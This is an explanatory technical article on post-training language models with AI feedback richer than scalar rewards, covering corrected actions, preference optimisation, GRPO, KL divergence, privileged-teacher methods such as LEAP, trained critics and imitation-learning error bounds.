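# Learning from AI feedback beyond scalar rewards: corrected actions, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

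## Scores, preferences, critiques and corrections as training signals

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large collection of text. Post-training then trains it to use that ability for tasks such as following instructions, solving problems or operating software. Much of post-training relies on feedback, where someone judges the model's output and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters in response. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Each score is a scalar reward, a single number for an output or a whole attempt. A judge that can read and write can provide much more than a number, including the action the model should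 have taken.

People were the first judges, and models have taken over much of the work in large part because they are cheaper. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a label from a strong model below one cent. Costs vary with the task. For labels used to train hate-speech detectors on TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports costs of 8.3 cents per human label and about 0.1 cents per label from GPT-5.2. Models also had to judge well enough to be useful, and Lambert dates reliable AI judging to the GPT-4 generation. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback, a model revised answers to fit written principles, and a model also picked the better of two answers. In *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence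 with Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give another reason to use models, arguing that even experts cannot label very hard tasks reliably. Models have only partly replaced people. Lambert describes human labels as noisy with little bias and AI labels as consistent but biased, and reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### One mistake, five kinds of feedback

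Suppose a coding agent, a language model that works on a software project through tools, has to fix a shop's billing system that prints yesterday's date on some invoices. The bug is in `timezone.py`, which converts times between zones. The agent instead opens `format.py`, which lays out the date on the page, adds a day to every date and stops. The tests fail because the invoices that used to be right now show a date one day late.

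Agents of this kind work in a loop. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, divide each turn into a reasoning step, an action and an observation. The state is all the information available to the agent when it chooses an action: the task, the files it has read and the output of earlier commands. An action is what the agent does next, such as opening a file. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at the task. The same terms can be applied to individual tokens, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state.

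Such agents often fail by looking in the wrong place, though how often depends on the agent and the project. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on long proposals for large software systems. On average across 28 agents, errors in locating the right code accounted for the largest share of failure, with 30.9 units of attribution against 25.3 for editing. In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), by contrast, 64 to 69% of failures across variants of GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3-235B came after the agent had reached and edited the right functions.

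The model in training is the student. A critic is a model that judges the student's output, and a teacher is a model whose own actions or token probabilities serve as training targets. A critic that writes corrections therefore acts as a teacher. For the invoice bug, the five signals might look like this:

| Signal | On the invoice bug | What it takes to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 out of 1 | One run of the tests, or a short verdict from a critic |
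| Preference | Attempt B is better than attempt A | Two rollouts and a comparison |
| Written critique | "The date is already wrong before it reaches `format.py`." | A critic that can locate the fault |
| Corrected action | Open `timezone.py` at the turn where the student opened `format.py` | A critic that can take the right step from that state |
| Token probabilities | At the file name, 90% on `timezone` and 2% on `format` | One pass of the teacher over the student's text, and access to its probabilities |

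A score is easy to obtain wherever tests exist, but it carries very little information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, count a pass-or-fail reward as one bit per rollout. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that this amount stays fixed however long the rollout is. Rollouts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an account of how the company trained its coding model. In a rollout with hundreds of valid tool calls, one call to a tool that does not exist barely changes the final reward.

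A preference between two attempts also carries about one bit of information, but that bit is about how the attempts compare. If attempt A opened `format.py`, attempt B opened `timezone.py`, and the two otherwise match, the label reflects the file choice. If both attempts edited `format.py`, the label only ranks two failures. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. The labels can be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports only moderate agreement among annotators comparing two long answers, and notes that one answer rarely beats another in every respect.

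A written critique can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a repair. Writing one can take little extra effort, even for people. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 419 seconds to compare two answers and 455 seconds, 9% longer, when they also marked and explained the passages they liked or disliked. But a critique only describes an action, and the student will not have the critique when it is deployed. When Song and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning over an attempt, a critique and a revision, the revisions improved but the first attempts gained little. Some further step has to turn the critique into a training target for the first attempt.

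A corrected action is such a target. It keeps the state the student was in and replaces the student's action, and together the state and the replacement form a training example called a corrected demonstration. Writing a correction is harder for the critic than giving a verdict, since the critic must be able to take the step itself and not just recognise a bad one. But a correction covers only one decision, not the whole task as a full demonstration does. Human experts can write corrections too, but CH-Wang and colleagues observe that editing model output directly is mentally taxing and hard to scale.

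The teacher's token probabilities provide a more detailed signal, grading every possible token at every position. They take less compute than this suggests because, according to Thinking Machines Lab, the teacher needs only a single forward pass over text the smaller student has already written and generates nothing itself. However, the trainer must have access to the teacher's probabilities, the two models often have to share a vocabulary, and a large vocabulary means many probabilities to handle at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only the top 16 tokens at each position. An even simpler version uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a low value then marks the token as bad without identifying a useful replacement.

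One type of signal can also be converted into another. For the missing-tool error, Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools at the faulty turn. With the hint in its context, the model assigned less probability to the wrong tool and more to a valid one. Cursor then used those probabilities as the training target for that turn only.

### Reweighting an action and naming one

Training on scores and training on corrections use almost the same formula. The policy-gradient update, which underlies most reinforcement learning for language models, is

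$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. Moving them in the direction of the gradient term makes action $a$, which the student itself chose, more probable in state $s$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the outcome was than some baseline. The update makes the action more probable if $A$ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

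Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of states with target actions $a^*$. Each training step moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$. The direction term is the one in the policy gradient, but there is no score in front of it, and the action comes from the dataset, so it can be something the student has never done.

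A penalty shifts probability to other actions the student was already likely to choose, whereas a correction can raise the probability of an action that was near zero. Suppose the student opens `format.py` with probability 70%, `invoice.py` with 29.9% and `timezone.py`, the right file, with 0.1%. It opens `format.py`, fails and receives an advantage of −1. After one step of size 1 on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, `format.py` falls to 56% and `invoice.py`, which is also wrong, rises to 44%. The right file only moves from 0.10% to 0.11%. An SFT step of the same size with `timezone.py` as the target would instead raise it from 0.10% to 0.47%.

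*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SFT equals a policy gradient whose reward is $1/\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s)$ when the student happens to produce the target and zero otherwise. An action with probability one in a thousand gets a weight of a thousand, which cancels out how rarely the student would have produced it. However, SFT does not check whether the target is correct. If the critic names the wrong file, SFT raises the probability of choosing that file just as readily. A policy gradient can use working tests for its reward, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

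### GRPO and its empty groups

The policy gradient needs a baseline, some idea of what score to expect. Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train an additional model to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, samples several rollouts of one task and compares them with each other. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

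$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. If one attempt in eight passes the tests, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, which shifts the student towards the attempt that passed.

If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the student learns nothing from that group. If the student solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability $0.99^8 \approx 0.923$. About 92% of groups then provide no training signal, and it takes on average about 13 groups, or just over 100 rollouts, to get one with a success. Tasks of middling difficulty provide a signal much more often. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that for success rates between 20%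 and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both a success and a failure. Very easy tasks often provide no signal, because eight successes also make every advantage zero.

This is common. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems with almost no successes the "dead zone". On its hard problem set, plain GRPO solved only about 35% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. This correlation cannot by itself show that the all-failure groups lowered performance, because a weak model fails whole groups more often and also scores worse.

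*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight rollouts of one programming problem, all of which failed. Four ran out of their 8,192-token budget without calling the code interpreter, and a fifth hit the limit after a single failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the turn limit and settled on a flawed algorithm. A reader of these transcripts could give different advice about the two kinds of failure, but the GRPO gradient for the group is zero because the rewards are identical. A score that counted the tests passed might have separated the attempts, though it still would not have shown a better algorithm.

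### KL divergence, and whose states the data contain

Training on a teacher's probabilities requires a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it changes when they swap places. Forward KL puts the teacher first and averages over what the teacher would do, so it penalises a student that neglects any of the teacher's options. Reverse KL puts the student first and penalises a student for doing things the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose the teacher sees two good moves and one bad one:

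| | Open `timezone.py` | Run the failing test | Edit `format.py` | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favours the student that covers both good moves, even though that student makes the bad edit a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the one that has kept only one good move. When the teacher is fixed, SFT on its sampled outputs minimises forward KL, because the two losses differ only by a constant. SFT can therefore add actions that the student lacked. Thinking Machines Lab describes reverse KL as selecting among behaviours the student already has.

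The standard form of GRPO also uses KL divergence to penalise the student for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. When every attempt in a group fails, this penalty is the only term left, and it pulls the student back towards that copy. Lambert notes that many recent systems for training reasoning leave the penalty out.

Training data also differ in where their states come from. On-policy data come from the current student, while off-policy data come from any other source, such as a teacher, a person, or an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the student meets when it acts by itself is called covariate shift.

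Which states the student trains on and how to measure disagreement there are separate choices, as Song and Zheng set out. In practice, off-policy training often goes with forward KL and on-policy training with reverse KL, and *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds its theory on that pairing. Song and Zheng add that having a teacher re-score an old rollout updates the judgement but leaves the states as stale as before. A corrected action is partly on-policy and partly off-policy. When the critic corrects a fresh rollout, the state, with `format.py` open on the screen, comes from the student, while the action the student learns to take there comes from the critic.

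## How a critic model produces a corrected action

A critic that corrects a student agent has to read the attempt, find a step worth changing and write what the student should have thought and done there. Published methods differ mainly in what information the critic has that the student lacks, and in whether they test a correction before the student trains on it. An early method dealt with single answers, and its critic had no extra information.

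In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. One prompt was a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to point out anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea and explained why. The training example paired the original prompt with the rewritten answer and left out the first answer, the critique and the added instructions.

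A rewritten answer has the same form as the original, so the same steps can be applied to it again. Bai and colleagues repeated them several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list, the "constitution". They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions. Harmfulness fell with successive revisions, and the revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first. The main purpose was to prepare for reinforcement learning, because a model that already gave roughly the right kind of answer would need less exploration and a shorter training run.

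Self-critique works for harmful content because the model can usually recognise the problem when asked. But an agent that has failed a long task often lacks a fact it needed, and it can't get that fact by rereading its own transcript. Correcting an agent can also be harder than doing the task from the start. If the agent has put the wrong object in the microwave, the critic must know that the object has to be taken out before the task can continue.

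### LEAP: a teacher that sees the hidden state

In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) gave the critic privileged information, which is available during training but not during deployment. The idea predates language models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) traces its theory to 2009, and *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a driving system in which a teacher with access to the true state of the scene trains a student that receives only camera images.

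Choudhury and Sodhi call their method LEAP, for Learning from Experts with Access to Privilege. One of its test environments is ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, where the student has 30 actions to complete a chore and sees only the objects in front of it. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train a first student, $\pi_0$, by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.
2. Let the current student attempt the training tasks, and collect the rollouts that fail.
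3. Give the teacher, GPT-4o, the log of each failed rollout together with the privileged information for that task.
4. Have the teacher write a corrected reason and a corrected action, and pair them with what the student had seen at that step.
5. Add these examples to all the earlier data, fine-tune the student and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the trainer keeps whichever student scores best on validation tasks. In symbols, the teacher samples its correction from

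$$(\tilde\rho_t, \tilde a_t) \sim \pi^E(\cdot \mid \rho_t, a_t, h_t, z_t),$$

where $\rho_t$ and $a_t$ are the student's reason and action at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history the student has seen, and $z_t$ is the hidden state. The student must later act on $h_t$ alone.

For each step, the log contains the observation, the allowed actions, and the student's reason and action. The privileged information depends on the environment. In ALFWorld, it lists the objects the task needs, their locations and an efficient sequence of actions. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it gives the required features, the price limit and the name of a product that fits. In InterCode Bash, where the agent writes shell commands, it is the correct command.

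The teacher's prompt includes instructions for finding the steps to correct. In ALFWorld, the teacher first summarises the student's mistakes, then rewrites the reason and action at every step. In WebShop, it is instructed to copy reasonable steps unchanged and concentrate on moments when the student is indecisive. A student that keeps browsing until its time runs out scores zero, while one that buys an imperfect product gets partial credit.

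Each correction assumes that the student followed its own path up to that step, so a set of corrections does not form a new rollout. If the student opened drawers 1, 2 and 3 in turn, the teacher may write "go to the countertop" three times, once for each position the student was in. LEAP requires the teacher to choose from the actions the game allows, but it has no step that carries out the corrected action to see what happens. It uses outcomes only to choose which student to keep, based on validation scores.

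### A usable and an unusable correction

Suppose the task is to heat a mug and put it in the cabinet. The mug stands on countertop 2, out of the student's sight, and the student is opening drawers one by one. The teacher knows where the mug is and wants the student to go to countertop 2. It could give either of two reasons:

- **Usable:** "I have found no mug in the drawers. People often leave mugs on countertops, so I will look there next."
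- **Unusable:** "The mug is on countertop 2, so I will go there."

The second reason is true, but nothing the student has seen supports it. A student trained on many such examples learns to name a location it has no way of knowing and walk there, and in a new kitchen it will probably name the wrong one. LEAP therefore prompts the teacher to base its reasons only on the student's history up to that step, leave out the privileged information, and offer a general principle that would justify the better action.

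Sometimes the teacher needs to change the action it recommends as well as the reason. If the mug were in the bathtub, no sensible principle would lead the student there, so a teacher that recommended the bathtub would have to make one up. Sending the student to the countertops first would waste a few moves in this game, but it would teach a better habit for later games.

### The realizability gap and the performance bound

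Choudhury and Sodhi measure how far the teacher's actions depend on what the student cannot know. They call this the average realizability gap:

$$\epsilon = \sup_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,h)\sim d^{\pi}} \Big[\sum_a \big|\pi^E(a \mid z) - \pi^\star(a \mid h)\big|\Big].$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the best policy that uses only the history. The sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities is 0 when they agree and 2 when they have no action in common. The expectation is over $d^{\pi}$, the situations that a policy $\pi$ reaches during a task, and the supremum takes the $\pi$ that makes the gap largest.

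The mug is equally likely to be in any of ten identical closed cabinets, and the teacher always opens the right one. The average distance between the student's and teacher's probabilities is then 1.8, close to the maximum, no matter how the student spreads its probability across the cabinets. If the teacher opened the cabinets in order instead, the student could copy it exactly and the distance would be zero, but finding the mug would take much longer.

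The gap appears in a lower bound on how well the student will do. After $N$ rounds of LEAP, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi^E) - T\,H\,(\epsilon + \gamma_N).$$

- $J(\pi)$ is the student's expected total reward over a task of $T$ steps.
- $J(\pi^E)$ is the same quantity for the teacher when it acts with the hidden state in view.
- $H$, the recoverability coefficient, is the most that a single action can change the expected total reward if the teacher takes over afterwards. It is small when mistakes are easy to undo.
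- $\epsilon$ is the realizability gap.
- $\gamma_N$ is the average regret of the training procedure, meaning how much worse the successive students fit the corrections than the best single policy would have. It shrinks as the rounds go on.

The proof starts from the difference in reward between teacher and student, which depends on how often the student departs from the teacher in the situations the student itself reaches, and on how much reward each departure loses. Each departure loses at most $H$, so the difference is at most $H$ times the average distance between the two policies. LEAP builds on DAgger, an older method for collecting corrections on the student's own mistakes. DAgger guarantees that for at least one student this distance is no more than $\epsilon + \gamma_N$.

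The bound can be loose. Suppose a 30-step task gives reward 1 for success, the teacher never fails, and regret is negligible. If no mistake lowers the chance of success by more than 0.1 and the gap is 0.05, the student succeeds at least $1 - 30 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 85\%$ of the time. If a single mistake can ruin the task, $H$ is 1 and the bound falls to −0.5, which guarantees nothing. The bound is more useful for showing a trade-off between teachers. A teacher that uses more of the hidden state performs better and recovers from mistakes more easily, but its gap is wider.

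To balance the two, Choudhury and Sodhi define a constrained teacher. It stays as close as possible to the fully informed teacher while keeping its KL divergence from an uninformed version of itself below a limit $\delta$. The gap is then at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$, so a limit of 0.02 caps it at 0.2. Tightening the limit makes the corrections easier to imitate and also worse, so the best setting lies somewhere in between. One way to approximate this teacher is to sample corrections both with and without the hidden state and to favour those with a high value of

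$$\log \pi^E(\text{correction} \mid h, z) + \lambda \log \pi^E(\text{correction} \mid h).$$

A correction scores well if it makes sense both to someone who knows where the mug is and to someone who does not. Computing this score requires the teacher's probabilities, which Choudhury and Sodhi could not get from GPT-4o, so they relied on the prompt's instructions instead.

### What LEAP achieved

The students were Meta's Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The results below come from supervised fine-tuning, which did better than preference optimisation when Choudhury and Sodhi compared the two on ALFWorld.

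| Environment | Student | Before LEAP | Best student | GPT-4o without the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success on unfamiliar games | 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop, score out of 100 | 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode Bash, success | 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| InterCode Bash, success | 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |

In two of the three environments, an 8B student outperformed GPT-4o, the much stronger model that had taught it, when GPT-4o acted without the privileged information it had as a teacher (last column). The student was therefore not compared with its teacher at full strength. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute the ALFWorld gain mainly to better searching. GPT-4o looks where internet text suggests objects usually are, whereas the student had learned where they tend to be in ALFWorld. On InterCode, GPT-4o was already strong without the privileged information.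 The 70B student only matched it, and the 8B student scored more than 20 points lower.

Most of the ALFWorld improvement came in the first round, which raised the student's success rate to 91.0%. The rate fell to 83.6% after the second round and rose to 91.8% after the third, which is only one more success than after the first in a test set of 134 games. The average number of actions per game also fell, from 18.6 to 11.3.

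A further experiment replaced GPT-4o with the student's own model and gave it the privileged information. This self-teacher raised the 8B student from 65.7% to 82.1% in one round and to 91.8% in two, matching the best result with GPT-4o. In ALFWorld, knowing the hidden state therefore mattered more than the teacher's general ability. Choudhury and Sodhi caution that this may not hold where only a strong model can turn the hidden state into a good action.

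They also tested how much of the hidden state a teacher should use, with five ALFWorld prompts ranging from almost none of it to free use. After one round, the student of the most restrained teacher succeeded in 73.1% of games, and the student of the middle one in about 91%. The student of the least restrained teacher fell from 88 wins in 134 games to 7 (5.2%). That teacher's corrected actions were right, but the reasons given for them revealed hidden facts, and training on them made the student lose most of its existing ability.

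### Which privileged knowledge carries over

The mug example can also show why privileged corrections work. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student trained with forward KL can at best match the teacher's behaviour averaged over all possible values of the hidden information. Suppose that across many games the mug is on a countertop 70% of the time, on a shelf 20% and in a drawer 10%. The teacher always goes straight to it. The student cannot see the mug, so it learns to choose those places with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, which is a reasonable way to search. Once it has found the countertops empty, the corrections split two to one between shelves and drawers, and it learns to choose between them in that ratio. If the mug is equally likely to be in any of ten identical cabinets, the average is 10% for each, and the student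 learns nothing about where to look.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme version of the cabinet case. A student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if they are all the same, so with ten bits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's attempt and repeats it at every position, which always succeeds. But the student can't predict the last bit from the earlier ones, so the teacher's targets average out to a fair coin flip at each position, which is what the student was already doing. Training therefore changes nothing, even though the student could easily have learned to write only ones.

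Knowledge carries over, then, when it recurs from task to task. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* cites a study consistent with this, in which self-teachers helped when the privileged information was a rule that applied to every input, such as a system prompt, and failed when it was the answer to one problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* offers a similar rule of thumb, that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

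Critics need privileged information most in the situations where it is hardest to pass on to the student. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a 1.7B model continued partial solutions that had led to wrong answers. It reached the correct answer in 77% of cases when shown a reference solution, compared with 37% without one. An unrelated reference gave only 32%, so the gain came from the reference's content. On partial solutions that a check had verified, the reference added just 4 percentage points. The teacher's advantage is therefore concentrated in failed states, where it depends heavily on information the student will not have.

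*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes how this can go wrong in an agent that works over several turns. Given a privileged instruction, the agent solved a music recommendation task in two turns. It fetched the list named in the instruction, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. After training to match this behaviour, the agent kept the confident opening and decisive manner when it ran without the instruction, but it could not work out which call to make or which field to filter. The damage may also take time to appear. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), useful learning dominates early in training and scores rise quickly, but the student later starts to memorise links between particular tasks and their hidden answers.

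*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) found that teachers made errors even when they had correct worked solutions, and that their reliability fell sharply as the privileged text grew longer.

### Training critics on the success of the revision

LEAP's teacher is a carefully prompted off-the-shelf model. Another approach is to train the critic. It can be trained to imitate good critiques, but a critique can resemble a good one and still lead to a worse answer.

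Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a critic of 770 million parameters to advise GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger whose parameters stayed fixed. The critic first learned to imitate existing critiques, then trained with PPO, where its reward was how close GPT-3's revised output came to a reference answer. On one task, putting lists of words in alphabetical order, GPT-3 alone got 63.7% of the lists exactly right. Advice from the imitation-trained critic lowered this to 38.9%, because the critic had learned from artificial errors that differed from the ones GPT-3 makes. Reinforcement learning raised the result to 66.1%.

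*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct reward. Its student model decides whether a post that combines text and an image is sarcastic, then revises its reasoning after reading a critique. The critic receives +1 if the revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The zero discourages comments that sound helpful but change nothing. The critic also receives two rewards with the same weight as this one, for following the output format and for scoring correct drafts high and wrong ones low. The critic and student train in turn, each with the other frozen, so that neither has to adapt to a model that is still changing.

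The two projects ran similar comparisons:

| What guided the revision | Alphabetical order, exact matches (RL4F) | Sarcasm, F1 score (ProCrit) |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 63.7 | 81.1 |
| Revision without a critique | 65.9 | 75.9 |
| Critic trained by imitation | 38.9 | 81.5 |
| Critic trained on the revision's success | 66.1 | 83.1 |

Training on success gave the best result in both, but by modest margins. In the alphabetical task, the trained critic beat the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" by only 0.2 points, while critiques known to be correct reached 75.9%. In ProCrit, removing the reward for successful revisions lowered the F1 score in the table by 0.5 points, less than the 0.9 lost by removing the reward for accurate scoring. Sarcasm detection is also a weak test of whether a critic can explain what to do instead, because there are only two possible answers and a critic can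 earn its reward simply by signalling that the draft is wrong. On a third dataset, drawn from Reddit, revision lowered the F1 score from 84.8 to 83.7.

In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for agents with a method they call Critique-Guided Improvement. At each step, the student agent proposes several actions. The critic assesses each action's contribution to the task, feasibility and efficiency, grades it from "Excellent" to "Very Poor", and suggests a revision. The student then writes the action it will take.

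To create training data for the critic, GPT-4 wrote critiques while looking at an expert's rollout of the same task. The researchers kept a critique only if the student completed the task after following such advice. An 8B model then learned to write these critiques without the privileged information in the expert rollout. LEAP has no such filter, but the filter checks only whether the whole run succeeded, so it can keep a poor critique if the student succeeded anyway. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* describes a narrower check for agents that operate phone apps. The teacher also sees the next screenshot, and its output is used for training only if the student chose the wrong action and the teacher recovered the correct one.

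Yang and colleagues tested the critic on WebShop, ScienceWorld (a game of elementary science tasks) and TextCraft (a crafting game). An untrained 8B student averaged 12.65 points across the three. It averaged 32.28 with GPT-4o as its critic and 61.44 with the trained 8B critic. When the student criticised itself, its average fell to 10.19.

A good critic helped less when the student had already been fine-tuned on expert rollouts. That student averaged 51.66 alone and 62.21 with the critic, barely more than the untrained student scored with the same critic. Fine-tuning had taught it the tasks but made it worse at using critiques. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained the student on its own revised actions. Some examples kept the critique in the context to teach the student to follow critiques, and others were complete successful rollouts without critiques. After three rounds the average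 reached 74.20, compared with 58.21 for a student trained repeatedly on its own successes without a critic. In the first round, leaving out the examples with critiques lowered the average from 68.50 to 50.37.

These scores have two limitations. The critic was still advising the student during the test, so 74.20 is the score of the student and critic together, whereas LEAP's students were tested alone. Yang and colleagues also report drawing 350 of their training simulations from the test set of ScienceWorld, where the gain was largest.

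### A critic that predicts what happens next

A critic without privileged information can still have information that the student lacked if it predicts where an action will lead. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make such predictions in words. In one example, a customer wants to make "a couple of exchanges", and a shop's customer service agent is about to submit the first. The critic predicts that this exchange will succeed but that the second will then fail, because the shop's rules allow only one modification. The revised action is to ask whether the customer wants to change anything else.

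In conventional actor-critic methods, the critic predicts a number, the total reward to expect after an action. It learns by comparing this prediction with the reward it has just seen plus its own prediction from the next state, a procedure called a Bellman backup. Hong and colleagues use the same procedure with text instead of numbers. After a real step, the model describes what is likely to happen from the new state onwards. This description, combined with what has just happened, becomes the target for the model's prediction one step earlier. A failure late in a task can therefore gradually change the model's predictions about the earlier decision that caused it, and the model can learn from old data as well as new.

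A single language model, prompted differently for each step, proposes an action, predicts what will happen next, writes a critique and produces a refined action. The refined action then becomes the target for supervised fine-tuning of the same model. The fine-tuning context omits the critique, so the model has to learn to choose the better action on its first attempt.

Hong and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning over the same number of training steps. On customer service tasks in a simulated shop, a 7B model solved 42% with their method and 32% with GRPO. On airline tasks, which were not used in training, it solved 22% with their method and 14% with PPO, the better of the two reinforcement learning methods there. A 32B model gained less, solving 56% of the shop tasks with their method and 52% with PPO. On competition mathematics, where the answer is a single step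 with no later events to predict, the 32B model scored 72.7% with their method and 73.4% with PPO.

In one variant, the trained critic chose the best of four actions sampled by the student instead of writing a correction, and the 7B model solved only 29% of the shop tasks. The better action was often missing from the four, and the critic had no way to add it. The full method depends on the base model being able to predict plausible consequences and act on them. It also trains the student on the refined action without first trying it out, so mistaken predictions can affect the training data.

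## Collecting corrections on the learner's own mistakes

A corrected action teaches the student what to do in one particular state, so it matters whether the training data contain states reached by the teacher or by the student. The teacher's states are the easiest to collect. In behaviour cloning, the trainer records the teacher doing the task and fine-tunes the student on the recordings. For the invoice bug, the teacher would open `timezone.py`, fix the conversion and run the tests, so the recording would contain only states that follow from good decisions.

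Suppose the student instead opens `format.py` and adds a day to every date. The project now has a bad edit and a newly failing test, and no recording shows how to undo the edit and look elsewhere. The student is therefore more likely to make a second mistake, which would take it even further from anything it trained on. In this way, covariate shift can grow as a task goes on. Language agents are especially prone to it because their own earlier reasoning and actions are part of the state.

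In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far student agents drift from their teacher as they fix software bugs. The students were models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both already trained on rollouts from the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers sampled 50 rollouts per model on ten tasks and used an embedding model to convert the history at each turn into a vector. The distance between student and teacher histories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Some of that distance may reflect differences in writing style, since the histories include the agents' own words.

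### What an early mistake can cost

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give worst-case bounds on the damage. A task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy. Suppose a cloned student departs from the teacher's choice with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured on the teacher's states. Then

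$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^E) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square arises because the student has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the steps that remain. If the student instead has error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^E) + u\,T\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the recoverability coefficient from LEAP's bound, measured as added cost instead of lost reward. The proof uses runs in which the student acts first and then hands over to the teacher. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the student acts differently from the teacher at that step, and then by at most $u$. After $T$ such moves, a run by the teacher alone becomes a run by the student alone.

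With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the student completes a task without a mistake about 60% of the time. The first bound on the extra cost is $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$, half the maximum possible. A student that did everything wrong after its first mistake would make about 10.9 wrong steps on average, so the bound is loose even in this case. The second bound is $0.5u$. If a mistake adds at most one step to the total cost, this bound is 0.5, and if it adds up to five steps, the bound is 2.5. If a single mistake can ruin all 50 steps, the bound is again 25, and training on the student's own states brings no guaranteed benefit.

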